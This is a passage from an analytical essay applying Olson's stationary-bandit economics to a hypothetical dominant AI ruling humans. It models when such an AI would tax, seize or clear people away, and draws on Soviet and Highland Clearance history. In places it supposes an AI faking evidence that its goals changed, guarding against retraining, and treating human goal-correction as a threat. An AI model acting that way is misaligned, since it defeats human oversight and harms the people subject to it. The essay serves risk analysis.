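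Command would also take fewer resources. The camps needed a guard for every ten prisoners, and those guards could be bribed or befriended. Cameras and machines might do the same job for a small fraction of 30 sacks per worker, the level at which force stops being worthwhile. The AI could punish far less often, too. If it caught every idle worker and never punished a diligent one, a penalty worth 6 sacks would give people the same incentive as the penalty of 100 under Stalin's courts. Life could look calm, with almost no arrests, even if people handed over more than Stalin managed to take.

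Human systems of extraction also tend to lose revenue over time. In Olson's account of the Soviet decline, small groups of workers and managers gradually learned to trust one another, agreed to do less work and kept more of the state's property for themselves. Henderson notes that by the late 1980s the government was receiving almost nothing from the enterprises that had once provided most of its revenue. Such cooperation depends on secrecy, so under an AI that could overhear every agreement, people might never win back what Soviet workers eventually did.

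Surveillance would help people in some respects. An AI that knew the size of the harvest would be less likely to starve them by mistake, as Stalin's officials apparently did in 1932. The AI might also see when exhaustion was about to make someone less useful, and let them rest.

Some kinds of work would remain hard to police. A camera can show that a woman is sitting at her desk, but not that she has thought of a better design and decided to keep it to herself. The AI would have to reward her, or at least avoid making her an enemy. This might not protect people much, because an AI that could tell which ideas they were holding back could probably have come up with many of them itself.

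Better surveillance would also mean that the AI gave up more by being generous. Near the peak of the revenue curve, a slightly lower tax barely reduces the ruler's revenue. But under command, if the AI fed the worker 30 sacks instead of 20 and he worked no better for it, the extra 10 would come out of its 80. An AI with a slight concern for people might therefore leave them comfortable if it could only tax them, but close to subsistence if it could watch and compel them.

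## Would an AI be patient enough to tax?

A ruler's reason to feed and heal the people he taxes largely disappears if he expects to fall next year. By Olson's rule, such a ruler gains by seizing any asset that is worth more now than the tax it will bring him during the rest of his reign. Suppose a mill is worth 100 sacks of grain and pays 5 a year in tax. A king with one year left would collect only 5 sacks in tax, so he takes the mill. He also stops repaying his debts and prints money to spend, because he expects to be gone before the inflation hurts him. A ruler with no interest in the future is a roving bandit again.

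So Olson thought subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". He defended dynasties for the same reason. A king's son is almost never the most talented person for the job, but a king who expects his son to inherit will care about harvests after his own death. An agreed heir also makes a struggle over the succession less likely. An autocracy has no independent body that could settle who rules next, because a body strong enough to install the next ruler could also remove the present one.

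A long-lived ruler would like to promise never to confiscate anything, since people who believed him would invest more and pay more tax. But no court can enforce an autocrat's promise. Olson concluded that such promises are never completely credible, because even a patient ruler may one day lose his heir or his hold on power and start to think short-term. He knew of no long line of absolute rulers who had always respected their subjects' property.

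### Do longer-serving autocrats protect property?

Olson later helped to test this in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996), which examined whether property was safer under autocrats who expected to stay. Nobody can observe how long a dictator expects to last, so the researchers used the number of years he had already ruled. This is a reasonable substitute, because new dictators are in the most danger. The chance of a coup attempt was 32 per cent in an autocrat's first year, 20 per cent in his second, and below 10 per cent in most years after the sixth.

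They measured the safety of property in six ways. One was the share of a country's money that people kept in banks instead of cash, since people who fear confiscation prefer cash. The others were two sets of risk ratings sold to foreign investors, bankers' ratings of the government's credit, inflation, and the premium people paid for foreign currency on the black market.

When Clague and colleagues compared rulers, those who had served longer did better on all six measures, though only three of the differences were statistically reliable. When they followed each country over time, five of the six differences were reliable. The effects were fairly small. In a country with an income of $2,500 per head, 75 per cent of the money would be in banks under an autocrat in his 25th year, compared with 73 per cent under one in his second year. One of the risk ratings would rise from about 17 to 20 out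 of 50.

Dictators who protect property may last longer because their economies do well. If so, good policy should also keep elected leaders in office, since voters can remove them more easily. But within countries, the link between a leader's time in office and the safety of property was weaker in democracies on five of the six measures. Clague and colleagues also tried to isolate differences in tenure that policy couldn't have caused, using the ruler's age when he took power and how long his predecessor had lasted. In this more demanding test, one measure reliably supported the theory, one reliably contradicted it, and the other four were too imprecise to count either way.

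The link was also much weaker for autocrats who faced a partly effective legislature. That fits the theory, in which a ruler's time horizon matters most when only his self-interest protects people, as would be the case under a dominant AI.

Other research found that long rule has the opposite effect. In *The dictator effect*, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2014) report that growth falls, inflation rises and institutions get worse the longer a dictator stays in office. They suggest that he finds it harder to get honest information and that power changes his personality. In an earlier version, *The Dictator Effect*, van Zanden and Papaioannou also raised the possibility that his time horizon shrinks.

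A dictator in his thirtieth year of rule may be both very secure and old, so tenure alone can't separate these explanations. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) describes two studies that come closer to separating them. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau found that growth deteriorates as autocrats age. Besley and Reynal-Querol found faster growth under hereditary leaders, but only where there were few other limits on the leader's power. Both results suggest that time horizons matter, although hereditary leaders made up only 6.4 per cent of the second study's sample.

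The political economist James Robinson's more basic objection, which Millemaci and colleagues also report, is that some autocrats with a large stake in their economies have still presided over economic collapse. He argues that the institutions that make a country rich, such as the rule of law, tend to threaten a dictator's hold on power. A dominant AI wouldn't have this reason to ruin its tax base, and it wouldn't grow old. If the human evidence carries over at all, it favours an AI that really does take a long view.

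### A long life and a long view

Thompson thinks an AI would be patient enough to tax. A digital AI can keep backups of itself, so it has no natural lifespan. Nearly all of its existence lies in the future, so he expects it to weigh the future much more heavily than a mortal human ruler would. In the main example, it would need a discount factor of only 0.67 to prefer taxing to seizing.

However, an AI could last forever and still care only about the near future. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible by the end of December. Even with backups on every continent, it could want to take everyone's metal before then. Its time horizon depends on its goal, which comes from how people trained it, rather than on how long its hardware can last.

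An AI that cares about the distant future might also doubt that it will still be in charge. If it expects a one-in-three chance each year of losing its power to tax, it should value next year's tax at two thirds of this year's, which is only just enough for it to hold back from plundering. It might lose that power if people built something stronger or if it created its own rival. Thompson assumes that the AI could control any AI it created, which Gans doubted.

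An AI still fighting for dominance would have more to fear. Clague and colleagues point out that an insecure autocrat seizes assets partly because he needs resources at once to pay his soldiers and allies. An AI racing against others could have a similarly immediate need for power stations and chips.

Being replaced wouldn't necessarily shorten an AI's horizon. If the next version has the same goal, the paperclips it makes are worth as much to the present version as its own. This is like Olson's dynasty but more reliable, since a king can't be sure that his son will want what he wants. Clague and colleagues found that longer rule went with safer property, whether they counted the years one man had held power or the years a ruling family or party had.

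If an AI expected somebody to alter its goals, next year's tax would pay for a project it doesn't care about, so it would have reason to turn people's metal into paperclips while it still could. A dominant AI wouldn't have to let people retrain it, but it might worry that its goals would change by accident as it improved itself.

### What the AI could earn with the loot

Even a secure AI with an endless horizon might prefer seizing to taxing, because it could invest what it seized. In the main example, seizing gives it an extra 60 units now but reduces its tax revenue by 30 units in each later year. If it invests the 60 units in factories that return 50 per cent a year, they yield 30 units a year for ever, which exactly replaces the lost tax. At any higher return, the AI does better by seizing.

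For an investor, a unit next year is worth what it would have to set aside today to get it. If r is the yearly return, the discount factor is:

δ = 1/(1 + r)

With an annual return of 50 per cent, the discount factor δ is 1/1.5, or 0.67. An AI might value a paperclip made in a thousand years as much as one made today and still discount next year's zinc at this rate, because it can invest zinc it has now to get more later. Its patience doesn't help people here, because a patient AI has strong reason to invest, and the better its investments, the more it gives up by leaving resources with humans.

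The chance of losing power can go into the same formula. If p is the yearly chance that the AI loses its ability to collect from people but keeps whatever it has already taken, then:

δ = (1 − p)/(1 + r)

The table compares the AI that could seize 100 units in the first year with the one that could seize 1,000. As before, taxing yields 40 units a year, and seizure leaves 10 a year to collect afterwards.

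| Yearly return | Yearly chance of losing power | δ | If it could seize 100 | If it could seize 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0.97 | Taxes | Taxes |
| 5% | 0% | 0.95 | Taxes | Seizes |
| 5% | 10% | 0.86 | Taxes | Seizes |
| 50% | 0% | 0.67 | Either | Seizes |
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | Seizes | Seizes |

Returns of 50 or 100 per cent a year would be extraordinary for a human economy. An AI whose factories could build more factories might achieve them for a while, but its returns would fall when it eventually ran short of land or energy.

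Whether the AI does better to tax or to seize depends on how long the boom lasts. Suppose it can double its investments every year during the boom and earns 5 per cent a year afterwards. Once the boom ends, a tax income of 30 a year is worth 600 units. An AI that seized and invested the extra 60, using 30 of the proceeds each year to replace the lost tax, would have 270 units after three years, so taxing would have been better if the boom ended then. After five years it would have 990, and seizing would have been better.

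Growth in human output would make taxing more attractive. If an AI gave people better machines, so that everything it could later collect from them grew by 20 per cent a year, its effective discount factor would be (1 + 0.2)/(1 + r). At a return of 50 per cent that is 0.8, and the AI would go back to taxing in the first case. The AI is therefore most likely to keep taxing when people's output grows nearly as fast as its own investments, but people would find it hard to keep up with a superintelligence for long.

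### What people have already built

Olson's rule about seizing assets was meant for a ruler with little time left, but it has an awkward implication for one with all the time in the world. A mill that yields 10 sacks a year pays 5 in tax at a rate of 50 per cent. If the ruler seizes it and runs it equally well, he gets all 10. Over an endless reign, the two choices are worth:

Taxing the mill: 5/(1 − δ)

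Seizing the mill: 10/(1 − δ)

Seizing the mill is worth twice as much as taxing it, whatever the discount factor δ. When δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 50 in total and seizing is worth 100. When δ is 0.99, the totals are 500 and 1,000. A more patient ruler values the tax more highly, but the value of the seized mill rises by the same proportion.

A human king may tax the mill rather than seize it because he needs the miller to run it. If his officials could get only 4 sacks a year out of it, he would be better off with the tax. An AI that could run the mill at least as well as its owner wouldn't have this reason to leave it with him.

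Seizing a mill also affects everyone else, because people who see the king take one will stop building them. Suppose they own 20 mills, each yielding 10 sacks a year indefinitely, and build one more every year as long as they trust the ruler. If he taxes at 50 per cent, he collects 100 sacks this year, 105 next year and so on. If he seizes all 20, he gets 200 a year, but nobody builds another. His yearly income from taxing would take 20 years to reach 200 sacks. Taxing is the better choice overall only if his discount factor is at least about 0.95, which means that he can't earn more than 5 per cent a year elsewhere.

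In this example, a patient AI would refrain from plunder only because it could tax the mills people haven't built yet. An AI that could build its own mills would lose much less by plundering. It would keep all 10 sacks from each of its own mills and only 5 from each of theirs, so, leaving aside the cost of construction, building one mill every two years would make up for the tax on all the new mills people would have built. It would also still have the 20 mills it had seized, so it would come out ahead however patient it was.

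An AI that still needed human labor would have to leave people some reason or means to work, but it could still take every mill in the country.

### Promises nobody can enforce

Governments face a milder version of the same temptation in a capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth that people already own. A levy that nobody expected and everybody believed would never be repeated wouldn't discourage saving, because the saving has already happened. But once people have saved again, the government will have the same reason to impose another. Economists call the promise of "only once" time-inconsistent, because the policy that is best to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out afterwards. Acemoglu's ruler, who raises the tax once the farmers have planted, has the same problem.

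A ruler can damage investment in this way without ever seizing anything. Suppose a mill pays its owner 5 sacks a year after tax, starting next year, and he could earn 5 per cent on his savings elsewhere. If he is sure of keeping the mill, it is worth 100 sacks to him. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the ruler will take it, it is worth only 30. He won't build a mill that costs 60 sacks, so the ruler loses the tax on it.

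Fear of seizure can be self-fulfilling. If subjects stop building because they expect the ruler to seize what they have, he has less future tax to lose and so more reason to seize it. People might not believe a dominant AI would tax moderately, even if it sincerely intended to.

Patience does make promises easier to keep when breaking them leads to later losses. *Taxing Capital to Protect It* (2026) models an opportunistic executive who can betray people in the first of two periods, which reduces their trust in him in the second. The more he values the second period, the less attractive betrayal becomes, even if the tax code stays the same. This result assumes that the value of trust to him in the second period is fixed, which could be badly wrong for an AI. Trust is valuable to a ruler because people who trust it invest. If an AI stops needing their investment, that benefit falls to zero,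 and more patience gives the AI no more reason to keep its promises.

An AI might be able to commit itself in a way no king could, by rewriting its own goals so that it no longer wanted to take more than the cap Thompson suggests. It would then have no wish to change back. But people would have to verify the change, and a system far cleverer than they are could presumably fake the evidence and give up less than it would by really changing. If people couldn't tell the difference, the AI would gain nothing from being honest.

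### How long people stay productive

Thompson compares the AI's lifespan with a human ruler's. But the AI has a reason for restraint only as long as people produce something worth taxing. If machines took over people's work in ten years, even an AI that expected to live for a million years could tax them for only ten.

The most favourable case for people is an AI that doesn't discount the future and has nothing useful to invest in. In the main example, taxing for N years brings it 40N units. Seizing brings 100 in the first year and 10 in each later year, or 90 + 10N in total. Taxing therefore brings in more if people stay productive for more than three years. If the first seizure would bring 1,000 units, they have to stay productive for more than 33 years.

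Even this comparison is too optimistic, because it assumes that the AI must seize people's property now or never. An AI could tax people while their work was useful, then take their land and buildings once it stopped being useful. If those assets keep their value, a patient AI with no better investments would prefer that plan to an immediate seizure, so its patience would delay the loss of people's property but not prevent it.

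If people knew when human work would become worthless, they might stop producing a surplus before then. Suppose everyone knows that human work will be worthless after the tenth year. In that year the AI has no later tax to protect, so it takes everything, and people who expect this produce only what they need for themselves. In the ninth year, the AI therefore has little future tax to protect, so it takes everything then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

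Real people probably wouldn't reason so neatly, and neither side would know which year would be the last. Each year, the AI would have to allow for the chance that the next year's tax never came. If that chance were 10 per cent, and the AI would then lose the opportunity to seize as well, its discount factor could be no higher than 0.9. That would be high enough for it to keep taxing in the main example, but not if it could seize 1,000 units at once.

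## Would human work still be worth taxing?

Thompson argues that even an AI that could do every job better than people would benefit from taxing their work, because it would have better uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines. A miner gives up nothing so valuable when he digs for zinc, so the AI gains by leaving the zinc to him and taking a share. In Thompson's view, this "creates the very tax base" that the AI then has reason to protect.

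He relies on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. A party has the comparative advantage in a good if it gives up the least other output to make it, even if it is worse at making everything. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a master weaver who is better than an apprentice at every task but still leaves the apprentice to wind the bobbins, because winding them would take time away from the loom.

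### An AI that leaves the mining to people

A hypothetical dominant AI runs 100 machines. It wants to build space probes, and it needs 400 tonnes of zinc a year for other projects. Around the mine live 100 people, who are worse than the machines at both jobs:

| | Zinc in a year | Or probes in a year | Probes given up per tonne of zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 20 tonnes | 10 | 0.5 |
| One person | 2 tonnes | 0.1 | 0.05 |

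Without people, the AI uses 20 machines to mine zinc and the other 80 to build 800 probes. If people mine 200 tonnes of zinc and the AI takes 80 tonnes in tax, it can move four machines from mining to building and make 840 probes. If it made people build probes instead and taxed them at the same rate, it would gain only four probes.

Thompson is right about this case. A person is ten times worse than a machine at mining and 100 times worse at building probes, yet the tax on people's work is worth 40 probes a year.

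The argument can grow stronger as the AI improves. If the machines become ten times better at building probes but no better at mining, the tax still frees four machines, and those four now build 400 probes. But if the machines become ten times better at both jobs, the tax frees less than half a machine. It is still worth 40 probes, in a year when the AI builds almost 10,000.

### What Ricardo's example leaves out

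Because this AI has exactly 100 machines, it has to build fewer probes when it mines more. A real AI could copy itself and build more robots. Suppose that building a machine takes as much effort as building 20 probes, that the machine lasts ten years, and that there is plenty of empty land and spare power. The AI could then replace the zinc it collects from people by building four extra machines, which would take as much effort as 80 probes, or eight a year over ten years. The tax would then be worth eight probes a year to the AI instead of 40, and less if machines became easier to build.

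A human factory owner who needs more workers can offer higher wages, but he can't quickly create more adults to hire. Ricardo could therefore reasonably treat the number of workers in England and Portugal as fixed.

Comparative advantage determines which job a worker should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* illustrates this with the decline in the number of horses.

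Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international treaty to stop superintelligence development, develops the same objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania, yet trade still cuts Freedonia's work from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic but objects that it assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. The example leaves out the food that workers need and the land they take up, which somebody else might want. Horses, for instance, needed hay, and after engines arrived their work didn't always cover the cost of it.

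He then applies this to sunlight. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with collectors to capture all its energy, leaving a gap for light to reach Earth would mean giving up about half a billionth of that energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't hand it over just because he is rich, and he wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could trade for their sunlight only if they could use it to produce more of what the superintelligence wanted than the superintelligence could produce with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

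*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees with his conclusion but not with his account of Ricardo. It explains that Ricardo's model shows both sides doing better by trading than they would alone, which matters only if both are free to refuse, and horses never were. A dictator of England who conquered Portugal would still assign each country the work that suited it best, but whether the Portuguese gained anything would depend on what the dictator wanted.

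This weakens Thompson's argument less than it weakens the hope of trading with a superintelligence as equals. His AI takes a share without asking, so he needs only the part of Ricardo's model that still holds after conquest, which is that the conqueror gains by using everyone's labour efficiently. But the reply also points out that a conqueror may prefer the land to the labour, and that conquerors have sometimes taken both.

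Commenters on the reply discuss the effort of supervising human workers. One imagines a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Given the ruined food and the hour spent watching the stove, most parents would pay the child not to help. Another answers that nobody knows what else a superintelligence could do with its time, and that the more valuable its other projects are, the more it gains by delegating. But if supervising the miners ties up five machines and their tax frees only four, the AI loses by keeping them, and it loses more when its other projects are more valuable.

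### Counting what people use

Thompson's condition for taxing has no term for the resources people occupy. One change brings them in. (The change is new here and does not come from Thompson.)

Let K be the yearly value to the AI of the land, energy and materials that people occupy. If the AI seizes everything, it removes the people and uses these resources itself. From the second year it therefore receives K, where in Thompson's version it received s, the little that ruined people still produced. As long as K is smaller than S, taxing is at least as good as seizing if:

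δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − K)

As in the main example, the first seizure S is worth 100 units and the yearly tax T is worth 40:

| Yearly value of people's resources (K) | AI taxes if δ is at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | No value is high enough |

When K is 40, the AI receives as much every year without people as with them, plus 60 extra units in the first year. Taxing therefore can't be the better choice, however patient the AI is.

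In the mining example, the tax is also worth 40, because it frees four machines that build ten probes each. If people's farmland and electricity could keep one more machine running, K is 10 and a fairly patient AI leaves people alone. If those resources could run four, K is 40 and the AI doesn't. An extremely patient AI would therefore keep people only if their tax freed more machines than their resources could run.

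The condition doesn't depend on the AI's total wealth, so the size of the Sun doesn't protect people. Even if the land under a city would provide only a billionth of an AI's income, the AI would still gain by taking it if the people there paid half that much in tax. By the same logic, a tiny tax could protect people who lived somewhere the AI had no use for.

Better machines could make a safe arrangement dangerous. Suppose people's resources could run one machine, and the machines become ten times better at both mining and building probes. The tax is still worth 40 probes, but K rises from 10 to 100. If the machines improve only at building probes, the tax rises to 400 and stays well above K. People are therefore safest if the AI gets much better at everything except their jobs, but it would then have an obvious reason to improve at those too.

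People could improve their position by becoming more productive, perhaps with tools the AI gave them. But this would enable them to pay more tax only if the tools worked better with people than without them.

The AI could decide separately for each group of people. It might clear a village from a sunny plain where it wanted solar panels and go on taxing another in the mountains. It could also lower K without losing any workers by housing them in barracks and taking the rest of their land. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity would need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People now use far more than that because they have fields, gardens and cities.

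Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing people produce. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, and that they might bribe it to limit any incidental harm it did them. But an AI that doesn't need the zinc people mine may still need the land above the zinc. People would also have to offer a bribe that the AI wanted and couldn't simply take.

### Which work would keep its value?

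Wages have risen alongside automation for two centuries, and most economists expect automation to create at least as many opportunities as it destroys. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that AGI could break this pattern because it could replace workers in every task, whereas earlier machines replaced them only in some.

The economist Pascual Restrepo is less pessimistic about wages. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he imagines an economy in which AGI can do any job with enough computing power, or compute, and the supply of compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and moving goods, while supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

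Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. If people did all the mining and AI did everything else, zinc output would stay the same while other output grew, until the shortage of zinc limited the whole economy and the AI had to start mining too. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's example never required both countries to specialise. When one is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. In the mining example, the AI digs most of its own zinc, so a tonne from people is worth only half a probe to it.

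People can still earn a living in Restrepo's economy, because their work saves compute that has other uses. If replacing a nurse for a year would take 500 units of compute, and each unit would add $100 to output elsewhere, her work is worth $50,000. Its value stays the same when the economy has a hundred times as much compute. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than they were before AGI. He also expects some supplementary work to remain entirely human because the pay is too low to justify automating it.

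This benefits people who own themselves and can spend their wages, but it limits how much a dominant AI could gain by taxing them. The most it could take from a nurse is the value of the compute she saves, minus what she needs to live on. K can keep growing until the AI reaches the physical limits of its technology, because better chips let it do more with the same land and electricity.

Human customers might keep some work valuable. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, suggests that the "relational sector" may stay scarce. This is work whose value depends partly on a person doing it, such as caring for a friend's children or singing in a bar. Restrepo is sceptical, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch.

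Even if Restrepo is wrong about parents, a dominant AI might gain nothing from their preference. People could go on cutting each other's hair and singing to each other, but the AI would have no use for haircuts and might have none for songs. Taxing a singer's income would be pointless unless the money bought something the AI wanted. The AI would have a reason to protect her only if her songs kept the miners working, and the value of her work to the AI would then depend on the value of theirs.

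A similar problem affects the case for human labour in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, which gives three reasons why people might avoid being replaced as horses were. Engines could replace horses almost completely, while people and AI may be good at different things. People can use new technology, which horses couldn't. And people will own the AIs and spend the profits on things that other people make. The last reason fails if the AI owns itself and everything else. The other two could still hold under a dominant AI, but they don't ensure that people produce more than they use. Tabarrok (2025) returned to the comparison with horses in *What About The Horses?* because it was one of the most common objections to his earlier argument that AGI would not make labour worthless.

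The economist Patrick Francois (2019) argues in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* that machines could never take over the job of deciding what machines are for. A society might tell its machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare and discover by 2050 that it also cares about animals. Somebody would then have to find out what the machines were doing to animals, explain it to voters and change the instructions. Francois thinks this work could employ a great many people, especially in countries where everyone has a say. But he assumes that people can stop machines that go rogue. A dominant AI would not want to hire people to correct its goals, and would more likely see this work as a threat.

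Physical work is more likely to remain worth taxing. Restrepo assumes that compute can eventually do any job at a cost the economy can bear. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes this assumption to reflect the old observation that it is fairly easy to get computers to do mathematics but hard to get them to see, walk and handle objects. If some essential physical jobs take enormous amounts of compute, people could keep doing them for a long time, or indefinitely if the supply of compute stopped growing or the jobs were impossible to automate.

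An AI ruler would want people to do physical work such as repairing power lines, since a repaired line is useful to it whatever its goals are. But heavy physical work is the easiest kind to extract by force, so the AI might have the least reason to pay these workers, even though their labour was the most worth keeping.

### A shrinking tax base

Human governments would face a version of this problem even if they kept control of AI. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood study how they could raise money as machines take over more work. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, begin with an economy that divides its output between workers and the owners of capital, such as machines and data centres. Call the workers' share w, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their hours when a tax takes more of their pay. The tax on wages that raises the most revenue is:

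Tax rate = 1/(1 + εw)

It raises this share of total output:

Revenue = w/(1 + εw)

The tax rate has the same form as the ruler's revenue-maximising rate in the earlier model, 1/(1 + e), with εw in place of e. If ε is 1, the results are:

| Workers' share of output before tax | Revenue-maximising tax on wages | Revenue, as a share of output | What workers keep, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
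| 67% | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 10% | 91% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |

The first row is close to today's division, in which capital receives about a third of output. As the workers' share falls, the best tax rate on wages for a greedy ruler rises towards 100 per cent. When people work less in response to a high tax, output hardly falls, because machines produce most of it. The remaining work also becomes scarcer and earns a higher wage, so the ruler's revenue holds up. Olson's subjects could defend themselves against a high tax only by producing less, and automation makes that defence much weaker.

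A smaller share of a larger economy can still be a larger amount. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), American workers' share of national income fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, and further automation would probably raise average wages, though some workers would lose. A dominant AI's tax base might therefore grow in absolute terms even as it became a trivial part of the AI's income. This would give the AI more reason to keep people, but not necessarily to maintain their living standards. Suppose output grows a hundredfold while the workers' share drops from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. By Korinek and Lockwood's formula, the most the ruler can collect roughly triples, while the amount workers keep falls by 94 per cent. In practice, the AI would have to leave its workers enough to survive.

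Korinek and Lockwood advise governments to shift taxes from wages toward consumption, and eventually to tax AI capital. They also favour heavy taxes on unimproved land, because land doesn't shrink or move away when it is taxed. They have in mind a government that shares the proceeds with its citizens. A dominant AI could use the same reasoning to take all the land, since it would lose nothing by leaving the owners with no return.

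The change might also come suddenly. In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek expects wages to rise while people are still needed to complement machines, and then to collapse once automation passes some threshold. If he is right, an AI's reasons to protect its taxpayers could stay strong and then disappear within a short time. People could infer little from rising wages about how long their protection would last.

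In late 2026, the cost of machine work was falling fast. A September report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. These figures don't measure how many people AI has replaced. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, which sells AI, describes what might follow. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster. Even in that scenario, human work would be well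 worth taxing in 2030.

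## What happens to people who yield nothing?

If human work ever stopped being worth taxing, a dominant AI would be in the position of the hunter-gatherers Olson described, who would have lost more by guarding captives than they gained from them. If a forager gathers 11 baskets of food a month and eats 10, five captives produce a surplus of 5 baskets, but their guard gives up the 11 he would have gathered, so the captors lose 6 baskets a month. If farming raises everyone's output to 20 baskets, five captives produce a surplus of 50 and the guard gives up only 20.

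Farming made people worth ruling, and cheap machines could reverse that. A farmer would still grow his 20 baskets, but an AI might be able to grow the same food with less effort than it would take to collect a share of his. It would then be no better or worse off whether he prospered or starved. Under Olson's theory, such an AI has no reason to protect or exploit him. He still wouldn't be safe. A band that has no use for captives may still want the river where they fish, and an AI might likewise want the farmer's land.

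### Leaving people alone, neglecting them or clearing them away

A ruler who leaves people alone lets them keep their land and feed themselves. Foragers could live well enough under such a ruler, but people in a modern city couldn't, because they depend on power stations, ports and water pumps. If an AI ran all of these and stopped supplying the city, most people there could die without the AI ever attacking them. Such neglect follows from Olson's reciprocal rule. A ruler who collects only a hundredth of any gain in output recovers his spending on a dyke only if it adds a hundred sacks for every sack he spends, and a ruler who collects nothing can't recover his spending on any dyke.

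Clearing people away is different, because the ruler has to want something they occupy. Let K be the yearly value to him of their land and other resources, as in the previous section, and let C be the one-off cost of removing them. If they yield nothing, he gains by removing them when:

K/(1 − δ) > C

Suppose the land is worth 10 units a year and removing the people would cost 300. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 values the land at 100 in total, so he leaves them where they are. One with a discount factor of 0.99 values it at 1,000 and removes them. A patient ruler cares more about future income, whether from taxing people or from using their land himself, so patience makes him more likely to keep people who pay enough tax and to remove those who pay nothing.

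### When sheep paid more than tenants

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands faced a choice of this kind between about 1750 and 1860. Earlier clan chiefs had wanted people on their land. Clansmen paid rent, often in cattle or grain, and fought for the chief. In return he gave them land and protected them in a region where the central government didn't keep order. He was quite close to Olson's stationary bandit, except that his clansmen believed they had a permanent right to rent land in the clan's territory. Scottish law never recognised this right, and the chiefs gradually stopped recognising it too. They came to think of themselves as commercial landlords, and after the Jacobite rising failed in 1746 they no longer needed private armies.

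For a time, the landlords still needed tenants. Colin MacDonald of Boisdale, a recent convert to Presbyterianism, harassed his Catholic tenants but eased off for a while because they could emigrate and leave him with empty farms and no rent. Even so, in 1771 he refused to renew the leases of 36 of about 300 families. Landlords on the west coast and the islands also needed workers to gather and burn kelp, a seaweed that yielded alkali for soap and glass. In 1803 Parliament passed a law that made emigration harder, which suited them.

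A few large sheep farmers could pay much more rent than many small tenants, and it took less work to collect. A farmer who kept Cheviots, the most profitable breed, could pay twice as much rent as one who kept the hardier Blackface. But Cheviots needed low ground in winter, and that was usually where the tenants grew their crops.

In a hypothetical glen, 50 families each pay £2 a year in rent, or £100 in total. If a sheep farmer offers £200 a year, the landlord gives up £100 a year by keeping the families. They work as hard and pay as much as before, but they could stay only by doubling their rent, which people living close to subsistence can't do.

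The best-known removals took place on the estate of Elizabeth, Countess of Sutherland, mainly in the 1810s. By one count she removed 15,000 people, or 3,000 families, and replaced them with 131,000 sheep. Her managers moved many of the families to plots on the coast, called crofts, which they made too small to live on so that the crofters would have to take up fishing or other work. The Countess was already rich. Her husband had inherited such a fortune in 1803 that one diarist believed he was the richest man who ever died. She also thought the new arrangements were good for her tenants and couldn't understand why they complained.

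Many crofters then lost their value as workers. Kelp had given seasonal work to 25,000 to 40,000 of them, but after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, manufacturers could buy cheaper alkali from Spain or extract it from salt. The price of kelp at Liverpool fell from £9 a ton in 1823 to less than £4 in 1828. Landlords who had tried to stop people from leaving now wanted them to go. Parliament repealed the 1803 law in 1827, and in 1841 a House of Commons committee concluded that the crofting parishes had 45,000 to 60,000 people too many, or between a quarter and just over a third of their population.

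When potato blight struck in 1846, the government pressed landlords to feed their destitute tenants. Many landlords decided it was better to pay for them to emigrate, and almost 11,000 people left this way between 1846 and 1856. Some had no real choice, because the alternative was eviction. In the south and east of the Highlands, by contrast, many of the new farms grew crops and needed labourers, so more former tenants could stay and work on them.

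The people landlords cleared had advantages that people under a dominant AI would lack. They could go to Glasgow or Canada. The law also gave them some protection. An officer of the local court charged Patrick Sellar, who managed some of the Sutherland removals, with culpable homicide. A court acquitted him in 1816, but a landlord's agent still had to worry about a trial. Landlords paid for passages overseas partly because they expected to have to feed anyone who stayed. An AI with no duty to feed people would have no reason to pay for their passage, and it might leave them nowhere to go.

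### What keeps oil states generous?

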